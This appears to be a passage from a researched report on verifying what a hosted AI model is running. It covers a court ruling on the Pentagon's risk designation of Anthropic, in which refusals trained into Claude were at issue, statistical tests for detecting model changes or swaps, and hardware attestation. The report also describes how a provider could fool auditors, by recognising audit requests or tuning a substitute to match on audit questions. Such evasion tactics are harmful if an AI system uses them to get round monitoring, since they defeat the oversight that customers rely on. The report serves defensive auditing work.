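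The majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it read the definition as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A refusal that the company trained into Claude for ethical reasons could therefore count as denying the Department use of the product.

Anthropic's evidence about deployed models didn't change this result. Bot Mutiny recounts that the company told the court it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A developer can influence a customer who will soon have to install its next model, even without a secret connection to the current one.

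Katsas had already moved in this direction at the hearing on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him asking Anthropic's side to forget about a kill switch "in real time" and consider the remaining concern that "the model is unpredictable." Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, suggested the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Someone at the hearing also said that AI would be totally different in three months. If so, a guarantee about today's weights would cover only a small part of what the Department was buying.

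Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao suggested unpredictability and distrust of the vendor might together justify the supply-risk designation. Axios notes that AI models in general are opaque, not just Anthropic's. The argument therefore depends mostly on distrust, which a court has no obvious way to measure.

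The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The majority accepted his preference for a "clean break" over the delay and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. Lin had found no evidence in her own record that the Department had considered any such measures.

The two courts disagree about whether a company can become a supply chain risk by openly training restrictions into a product and refusing to permit certain uses. The D.C. Circuit majority had more latitude on this question because the second law is worded more broadly. The courts don't contradict each other about whether Anthropic can alter a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit did not base its decision on that ability, and it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

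### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Department which uses it would not allow, and in her view Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such restrictions.

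She also argued that, under the majority's reading, a company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her argument matters for any developer that wants to make a binding promise about its model. If an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation, developers have less reason to disclose what they train into their models, even though customers need that information to judge a copy they cannot read.

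A reasonable reply to Henderson is that a product that openly refuses to do something can still badly let down a customer. But the Department could buy a different product, and Lin stressed that nobody disputed its freedom to do so. The designation went further by restricting what the Department's contractors could use.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's main arguments are that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive, that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling, and that the Secretary did not give Anthropic a required chance to respond.

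Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's statements about the law point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. When Morse wrote, on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision, and the designation under section 4713 remained in force.

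### What an isolated copy leaves to trust

Michael's memorandum and the later arguments in court mixed several fears together. Isolation deals completely with some of them and doesn't touch others.

| Fear | Does an isolated copy remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shuts the model down during an operation | Yes | Nothing more needed |
| Anthropic alters the weights or guardrails during an operation | Yes | Nothing more needed |
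| The model drifts as new data arrives | Yes for the weights, though new documents can still change its answers | Control over what the model reads |
| The model already contains a hidden bias or backdoor | No | Tests and inspection of the weights, with limited power |
| The model openly refuses some tasks | No | Tests before purchase, or another supplier |
| The next version has new restrictions | No | Keeping the old version, or another supplier |
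| Anthropic forbids some uses by contract | No | Different contract terms |

Freezing a copy can even make an open refusal more of a nuisance, because isolation stops Anthropic from removing a restriction as well as from adding one during an operation. If Claude declined to analyse a certain kind of intelligence report, the Department would have to ask Anthropic for a new model and would be stuck with the refusal until it arrived.

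The arrangement resembles a smart contract that moves users to new logic only if they opt in. The Department can test a new model for as long as it wants and keep the old one if it doesn't like the results. In principle, this protects it from an unwelcome successor. In its remark about amber, the majority claims that this protection is worth little because a military that keeps its old model falls behind.

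A simple calculation shows how the old model's value affects the decision. Let *v* be the value of a new model that works as intended, *L* the loss if it contains something harmful that the tests missed, *q* the probability of that, and *u* the value of keeping the old model. The customer should accept the new model if

(1 − *q*)*v* − *qL* > *u*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is 15, *L* is 85 and the old model is worth 10. The customer should then accept the new model as long as *q* is below 5%. A year later, when opponents have better systems, the old model may be worth only 7, and the customer should accept the new one as long as *q* is below 8%. The customer now has reason to take a bigger risk on the developer's next model, even though neither the old weights nor the developer's honesty has changed.

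How quickly *u* falls depends on the customer. The hospital's letters may need no more skill next year than they do now, so an old model that staff understand could remain good enough for a long time. A copy beyond the developer's reach might therefore resolve most of the hospital's concerns. The Department faces opponents who are improving their own systems, so its old copy loses value even if it works exactly as it did at first.

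Open weights would reduce this dependence in one respect, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, remove refusals and build a successor without asking the developer. The Department could have done this with an open-weight model, but it would have had to do the training and testing itself. It would still have started from weights that somebody else had trained, along with any backdoor in them. Each new version would also need its own hash and tests, and the soldiers using it would have to trust the Department's engineers instead of Anthropic's.

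## Detecting a change from outside

A customer of a closed model can't inspect its weights or servers, but can keep sending the endpoint the same questions and saving the answers. If the hospital's model answers differently in April than in March, something in the service may have changed. The wording of a hosted model's answers also varies when nothing has changed, so the hospital has to compare two collections of answers instead of two single answers. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

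The first collection can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, or from a reference copy, which is a separate installation of the model that the hospital trusts. A reference copy can reveal a wrong model on the first day, whereas an earlier sample reveals only later changes. If the endpoint served the wrong model from the start, the two samples from it will match. Customers of a closed model usually have to use an earlier sample, because only the developer has the weights.

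### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the hospital asks its model to name a colour, five times in March and five times in April. In March it gets "blue" four times and "green" once, and in April the reverse. A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. The hospital mixes the ten answers, deals them at random into two groups of five and records the gap between the groups. It repeats this many times and computes

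*p* = (shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) / (all shuffles)

If the model hasn't changed, the labels "March" and "April" are arbitrary, and the real gap should be typical of the gaps that shuffling the labels produces. Here 52 of the 252 possible splits have a gap at least as large as the real one, so *p* is about 21% and the hospital has little reason to suspect a change. With 20 answers from each month in the same proportions, *p* would be about 0.04%.

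The hospital raises an alarm when *p* falls below a limit that it chose beforehand, often 5%. If P stands for the probabilities of the model's answers in March and Q for those in April, two numbers describe how well the test works:

false-alarm rate = Pr(alarm | P = Q)

power = Pr(alarm | P ≠ Q)

The threshold for *p* sets the test's false-alarm rate. The test's power, or its chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the number of answers, so the same test can be likely to detect one alteration and very unlikely to detect another.

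Counting identical answers works for colours but not for letters to patients, since two letters are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a score *k* for how similar two answers are:

MMD(P, Q) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

E means the average, *y* and *y*′ are two independent answers from P, and *z* and *z*′ are two from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so the result is zero if the sources are the same. Suppose the true probability of "blue" was 80% in March and 20% in April, and let *k* be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers would match 68% of the time if they came from the same month and 32% of the time if they came from different months,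 so the MMD would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.72.

For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Treating words as tokens, "Dear Mrs Jones, your results are normal" and "Dear Mrs Jones, your scan is normal" agree at five positions out of seven. A test based on this count can miss some differences entirely, but in practice it needs far fewer answers than a test based on exact matches.

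### An audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages and collected an average of ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions they had quantised or modified to leave a statistical watermark in their text. It also had more than 50% power against a model they had trained further on computer code, although the snippets had nothing to do with code.

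Many endpoints return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so an outside auditor often has to compare characters. This makes the test much weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 8-bit quantisation only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the character version on 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both Meta's published weights at full precision and the same weights at 16 bits. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. No audit cost more than $1. The test has low power to detect 8-bit quantisation, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have served altered models.

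Some of the deviations were large. On the Wikipedia snippets, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test can't identify the cause, but Perplexity's answers appeared to vary less than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could cause even with the right weights. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

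### Monitoring cheap enough to run every hour

An audit that costs under $1 becomes expensive when repeated every hour. The DailyBench project ran a standard benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. At GPT-4.1's prices, running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year for each endpoint.

Chauvin and colleagues cut this to 14 cents with a method they call log-probability tracking. Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave them. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers for up to 20 candidates. They fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the monitor compares averages:

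S = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

Here *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of candidate *i* in the first sample, *b̄*ᵢ is its average in the second, and *n* is the number of candidates seen. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The method works with an unrelated prompt because training or quantising a model typically changes weights throughout the model, which shifts its response to almost any prompt.

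Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change each method can detect. It takes an open-weight model and produces 58 altered versions by training it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives an altered model a higher difference score than it gives the unaltered original. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Across five models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Gao and colleagues' test 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of training on one example, but all three methods performed poorly when the training changed only an adapter.

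Its main weakness is that it depends on the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a website that resells access to hundreds of models, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the requests more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

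### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a method, B3IT, that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two candidates for the first token have equal scores. If the first candidate leads the second by *d*, and no other comes close, the service picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/T))

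where T is the temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights raises *d* from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1 the probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001 it jumps from 50% to 99.995%. If *d* had started at 1, the same change would have had no visible effect at the lower temperature, because the service already picked the first candidate every time. The paper proves a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes to a model become nearly impossible to detect on prompts with one leading token and, with rare exceptions, extremely easy to detect on prompts with a tie.

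Rounding makes such ties common. B3IT finds them by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the prompts whose answers vary. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check takes 15 requests, three per prompt.

Three answers per prompt are enough because the test uses five prompts. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers to each prompt has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row on one prompt, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five. A model whose ties have broken will do so every time. On TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that needed only text reached 0.88 but cost $67.

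Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. Models that reason before answering are harder to monitor. If the provider hides the reasoning, as Amazon did with two OpenAI open-weight models, the method fails because outsiders can't see the first token.

After a change, B3IT may also need new prompts, because the old ties have broken. Stability Monitor, a system that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, avoids this by using the same prompts for every model, at a cost of 800 short requests per check. It converts the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and computes the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new ones Y:

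2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

This has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. In trials on their own machine, Leshin and colleagues got an alarm at the next check each time they switched to another model, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit weights. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly checks. There were no false alarms.

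### Changes that the monitors found

A monitor that runs every hour performs 8,760 tests a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 438 false alarms if nothing changed. To limit false alarms, log-probability tracking compares each day with the one before and reports a change only if the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This suits sudden switches better than gradual drift. B3IT requires the new behaviour to last at least four days. Stability Monitor adds up evidence over several checks, using a statistical method that accounts for repeated testing.

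Even with the strict threshold, Chauvin and colleagues identified 37 suspected changes when they tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers in 2025, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the original files never change. The other three included Grok 4 at xAI and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis later saw OpenAI's system_fingerprint labels vary constantly. The two studies covered different periods, but both results could occur even in the same period if most of a provider's configuration changes barely affected the model's answers.

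The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On an endpoint at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small adjustment to the tokeniser.

B3IT found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one of these has a documented explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many weights. Customers whose software still used the old name got answers from the new model. The company had announced the switch in its public changelog, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that nothing alerted customers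 whose software was already running.

In its documentation, Together AI describes the two models as having the "same lineage". Its policy is to avoid redirecting customers automatically when a new model behaves very differently or costs over 10% more, and to give them two weeks to switch themselves. It must therefore have judged this replacement similar enough to redirect automatically, but Chauvin calls the new model "entirely different". The hospital would have needed to test the new model on its own letters to decide which of them it agreed with.

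In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found large differences between them. Moonshot's own endpoint never triggered an alarm, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's did. In December, another provider, Parasail, triggered an alarm and confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct even though Parasail had a good reason for the move, because the test is designed to detect any change in the answers, not only those caused by a change in the weights.

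### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

A customer with a reference copy can test whether the endpoint serves the right model today. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for open-weight models on other companies' servers. The test sends each question to the endpoint only once, and the questions can be ordinary ones, so the audit looks much like normal use.

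For each question, the auditor also generates *m* answers on the reference copy. Every answer gets a score for how unusual its words are by the copy's standards. The score starts from each token's position in the copy's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of these positions. The auditor then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the others:

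*r* = (reference answers with a lower score + U × ties) / *m*

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 reference answers and ties with none, *r* is 0.37. If both run the same model, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce values that bunch together, for example near 1 if its word choices often seem odd to the reference copy. With the values from *n* questions in increasing order, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly they are spread:

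ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Zhu and colleagues report that, with the same number of requests to the endpoint, their test has higher statistical power than Gao and colleagues' test to detect quantised models, models with extra training, hidden system prompts and complete replacements.

An auditor without the weights can sometimes use another endpoint as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprints models by their answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". These answers are not truly random, and each model has its own pattern. In Bruckner's samples, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The full set has ten such tasks in four languages, and collecting fingerprints from 165 models cost $34.44 in total.

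To check an endpoint, the auditor compares its fingerprint with one from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. The method is therefore useful for checking a closed model that a reseller offers under the developer's name. It does not protect against the developer, who could change the model on both endpoints at once.

With the full set of tasks, the test rejects the right model 7.3% of the time and accepts a wrong one equally often. With only eight task-and-language combinations, about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6%. If few endpoints serve the wrong model, most of the endpoints the test flags will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. At a 7.3% error rate, the test would flag about nine of them and about 72 of the others, so only one flag in nine would be correct. An auditor would need a second, stronger test before accusing anyone.

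Endpoints run by honest providers can also differ. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, and ten of those pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 directly from OpenAI gave noticeably different distributions. Bruckner lists innocent explanations, including updated weights and openly permitted quantisation. The study leaves out every model whose reasoning can't be switched off, so it covers only part of the market.

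### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could save money by sending a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the share is 1%, and an auditor can always recognise a swapped answer. If the provider chooses the requests at random, the chance that 300 independent checks miss all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. As with the hospital's letters, a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks.

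In practice, an observer can seldom tell from an answer which model wrote it. If only one swapped answer in ten is recognisable, the chance that a given check detects the substitution falls from 1% to 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that all 300 checks miss it.

Detection is even harder if the right model also sometimes gives suspicious answers. Suppose 1% of its answers look suspicious, compared with half of the other model's. In 300 checks, an honest provider would produce three suspicious answers on average, and one that swaps 1% of requests would produce about four and a half. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor can raise an alarm only at seven or more, which would catch the substitution only about 16% of the time. Catching it 90% of the time would take more than 4,000 checks.

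All these figures assume that every request has the same chance of going to the other model. If the provider instead moves 1% of its customers to the cheaper model, an auditor with one account will get answers from only one of the two models. That auditor would miss the substitution 99% of the time, whether it ran 300 checks or 3,000. The auditor needs many accounts, preferably in different regions and used at different times of day.

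*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of odd but honest answers. Providers choose their own temperatures, limits on unlikely words, penalties for repetition and default system prompts, often without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with one standard setup may mistake these choices for a different model. Such settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds a few that remain strange, and the method uses this difference to tell them apart.

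The auditor runs each answer through a reference copy, which gives every token a surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. The answer's overall strangeness is

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ the surprisal that the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² its variance. The auditor finds the single temperature that brings the total of all the *z* scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if the count exceeds a limit, which the auditor sets beforehand by running the same model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

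On 26 apparently honest endpoints serving a Qwen or a Gemma model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Mei and colleagues then mixed in answers from cheaper or older models. When 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute, their test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. They also adapted the tests from Gao and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues to allow for the same range of honest settings, and neither adapted test ever detected the 10% substitution. The comparison may favor the new method because the other two tests were modified, but it shows how much detection power a test can lose by allowing for honest variation.

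The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. On short answers from one provider, the audit detected it 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the older release. An old version that writes very much like the new one may matter little to the hospital, but using it would still break a promise about exact weights.

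Repeated audits can make up for the low power of a single audit. If each audit has a 33% chance of detecting a continuing substitution, and the results are independent, twelve monthly audits have a 99% chance of detecting it at least once. But if each audit also has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. The auditor would have to follow up each alarm with a larger test.

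Only some of these methods work on a closed model, because several require the weights.

| Method | What it compares the endpoint with | Requests per check | Can it monitor a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test, Gao and colleagues | Reference copy or earlier sample | About 250 | Yes, with an earlier sample |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Reference copy | One per question | No |
| Log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier sample | 10 in the benchmark | Yes, if the endpoint returns log probabilities |
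| B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier sample | 15 | Yes, if its first token is visible and it has suitable prompts |
| Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues | Earlier sample | 800 | Yes |
| One-word fingerprints, Bruckner | Trusted endpoint, or potentially an earlier sample | About 120 to 600 | Yes, if it can answer without reasoning first |
| Strange-answer count, Mei and colleagues | Reference copy | 200 | No |

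### Why a clean result is not proof

A two-sample test can provide strong evidence that a service has changed, but it can't show that the service has stayed the same. When *p* is 40%, the answers are compatible with no change or with any change too small for the test to detect. Collecting more answers lets the test detect smaller changes, but some possible changes will always be too small to detect.

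The result also covers only the prompts that the auditor tried, so a new backdoor could easily escape notice. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that monitors that read only the first token would not notice if a provider made answers shorter at busy times by adjusting when the model stops, because the first token would stay the same. A provider could also switch models after one check and switch back before the next.

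A positive result doesn't identify the cause of the change. If the hospital's monitor raises an alarm, the developer may have retrained the model, edited the system prompt or replaced a broken machine. The hospital can ask, but it can't check the developer's reply from the model's answers alone. A developer that promised only to keep the weights fixed can always blame the hardware. If the developer published a list of changes to the serving configuration, the hospital could look for alarms that no listed change explains.

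All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that can recognise an auditor's requests could answer them with the promised model and use another for its customers. Auditors can make this harder by asking questions that resemble ordinary use and sending them from many ordinary accounts. A provider caught favouring auditors would also probably lose more trust than one that had failed to announce an update. But collecting more answers can't rule out a substitution, because every answer the auditor receives could come from the promised model. Trusted execution environments avoid relying on the answers by having the server's hardware report which software it loaded.

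## Hardware that reports what it is running

Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a dishonest provider can change a model and then tune the new version to match the old one on the questions an auditor is likely to ask. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it loaded there.

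Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, explains that newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer and can run ordinary server programs. Language models also need GPUs, so operators pair a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with an Nvidia GPU that has its own protected mode.

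### From start-up to the first prompt

Suppose the developer of the hospital's letter-writing model runs it in a TEE. Before any doctor's notes leave the hospital, its software and the server go through these steps:

1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one there.
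3. The hospital's software sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the program's public key.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, using a chain of certificates that leads from this processor's key to the chip maker.
6. It compares the measurement with the values that the developer has published.
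7. If they match, it encrypts the notes so that only the program inside the TEE can read them.

Many systems build up the measurement one component at a time:

*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(component *k*))

As before, H is a hash function and ‖ joins strings. Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. Malicious software that starts late can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

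The random number stops the developer from replaying last month's report, and the public key stops the developer from forwarding a genuine report from one machine while another reads the notes. Few customers could have assembled all this themselves in early 2025. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes building a prototype because no ready-made code existed to protect the whole path from a laptop to a cloud GPU.

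A customer can also have a specialist check the evidence. The AI company Cohere uses an Intel service to confirm that the evidence is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to the measured environment, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

### Getting the weights into the measurement

A valid report may reveal nothing about which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the checks needed to link the report to the model. In their system, the hardware measures the core of the operating system, a small set of start-up files and the line of settings that the operating system receives. It doesn't measure the disk, which holds the program that runs the model. They therefore put the disk's expected hash in the settings and added a start-up program that checks the disk against it. The program on the disk then checks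 the hash of the weights. Without that last check, the report would look the same whichever model the server loaded.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a design with this property. The program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader, which must prove to a key service that it is the approved loader before it receives the key to decrypt the weights. One loader can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This suits a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. But the hospital would learn only that an approved loader had handled its notes, and the developer could give that loader a different model every day.

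The developer could fix this by putting the expected weight hash in the measured settings and making the loader reject any file that doesn't match. Alternatively, the loader could hash whatever file it receives and add the result to the report, so the same loader would work for many models.

The serving configuration needs similar treatment.

| Part of the service | How to cover it | What could change unnoticed otherwise |
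|---|---|---|
| Weights | The loader checks them against a measured hash | The whole model |
| Adapters | The loader hashes them too and refuses unlisted ones | Behaviour, through a few extra weights |
| System prompt and chat template | Keep them on the measured disk | The model's instructions |
| Filters | Run them inside the TEE from the measured disk | Which requests the service blocks |
| Sampling settings and precision | Put them in the measured settings | How varied or accurate the answers are |
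| Routing | Encrypt each request to a key in the report | Which machine reads the request |
| Web pages and outside tools | Save copies, since the TEE can't measure a remote website | What the model reads |

If a system prompt contains the date, the developer can measure the template and the code that inserts the date rather than the finished text, so that the measurement doesn't change every day.

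The measurement is only a string of characters, so the hospital also needs to know which software it stands for. As with a smart contract, somebody has to build the published source code and check that the result matches the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage of the build, including the compiler and the packaging tools, has to give identical output each time. If only the developer can build the software, nobody else can be sure that the running version matches the source.

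The weights can stay secret. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one hash, with the program in the TEE checking the weights against that hash every time it starts. The hospital doesn't have the weight file, but the attested program does, so it can check the developer's weight commitment on the hospital's behalf.

### A public list of approved versions

An attestation describes one machine at one moment. A developer could run the promised model for auditors and a cheaper one for the hospital, give both genuine attestations, and tell each that the measurement they see is the approved one.

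A transparency log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures, makes this much harder to hide. The developer enters every approved measurement in it, and the hospital's software refuses to send notes to a server whose measurement isn't there. Anyone can then see how many versions exist and when each appeared.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs with H(left ‖ right), and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. In a log with 1,048,576 entries, the operator can prove that a measurement is present by supplying 20 hashes, which the hospital uses to recompute the root. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent monitors have to compare the roots they receive.

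The log can reveal changes only to what its measurements cover. If they cover a general-purpose loader but not the weights, the developer can replace the model without adding an entry.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known system that combines attestation with a public log. It handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar service on ordinary server hardware, calls Apple's design the state of the art.

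Apple described the system in June 2024. Its servers use Apple's own chips and run a reduced operating system with no remote login for staff. Apple publishes the measurements of the servers' software in an append-only log. A user's phone encrypts each request before sending it, so that only servers running software in that log can read it. Apple also promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days of its entry in the log, so that researchers can inspect it. A new version could therefore be in use for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although they would know that it existed.

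Requests travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. This makes it hard to send a particular person's requests to a compromised server. A similar arrangement would help auditors of a hosted model, because a provider that couldn't tell which requests came from auditors couldn't give them the promised model while giving everyone else a different one.

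Apple designs the chips, runs the servers, maintains the log and writes the phone software that checks the reports. Users therefore depend on outside researchers to notice if something is wrong. Apple also hasn't promised to stop making changes. A phone will accept new server software as long as it is in the log.

OpenPcc is less favorable to Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, saying that outsiders can't easily verify Google's assurances because the software is closed-source and Google has released no compiled copy to inspect.

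### Private prompts and proven models

Companies have built most of these systems to keep prompts private, and demand for this privacy grew in 2026. Anthropic began to require business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

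A hospital that worries about privacy wants to know that the server's software won't store or leak its notes, and hardly needs to know which weights are running. If it worries instead that the model might be substituted, it needs the weight hash in the report, and might accept an operator that could read its prompts but not alter the running program. One TEE can serve both purposes, but only if its designers include the evidence each requires.

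Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs covers keeping customers' data and the developer's weights secret. In September 2026 the company announced a scheme that stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and sends safety alerts directly to them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic planned to make the scheme generally available later in the autumn. The scheme gives customers control of their data but no evidence about the weights.

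OpenAI first previewed automated safety-monitoring software, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that looks for misuse across many requests and sends the company only a limited signal, such as the type of activity. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts inside attested hardware. The aim, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), is to let companies use OpenAI's models without OpenAI seeing their data. 凤凰网 reported that the product was at the alpha stage and had no published price. Private Inference could be used to prove which model is running if OpenAI added a hash of the model's weights to its attestation reports and published the approved values.

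Cohere was already selling such a service in September. Its Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated installation, and the company says every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the server starts. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so auditors can confirm it doesn't record or export customers' data.

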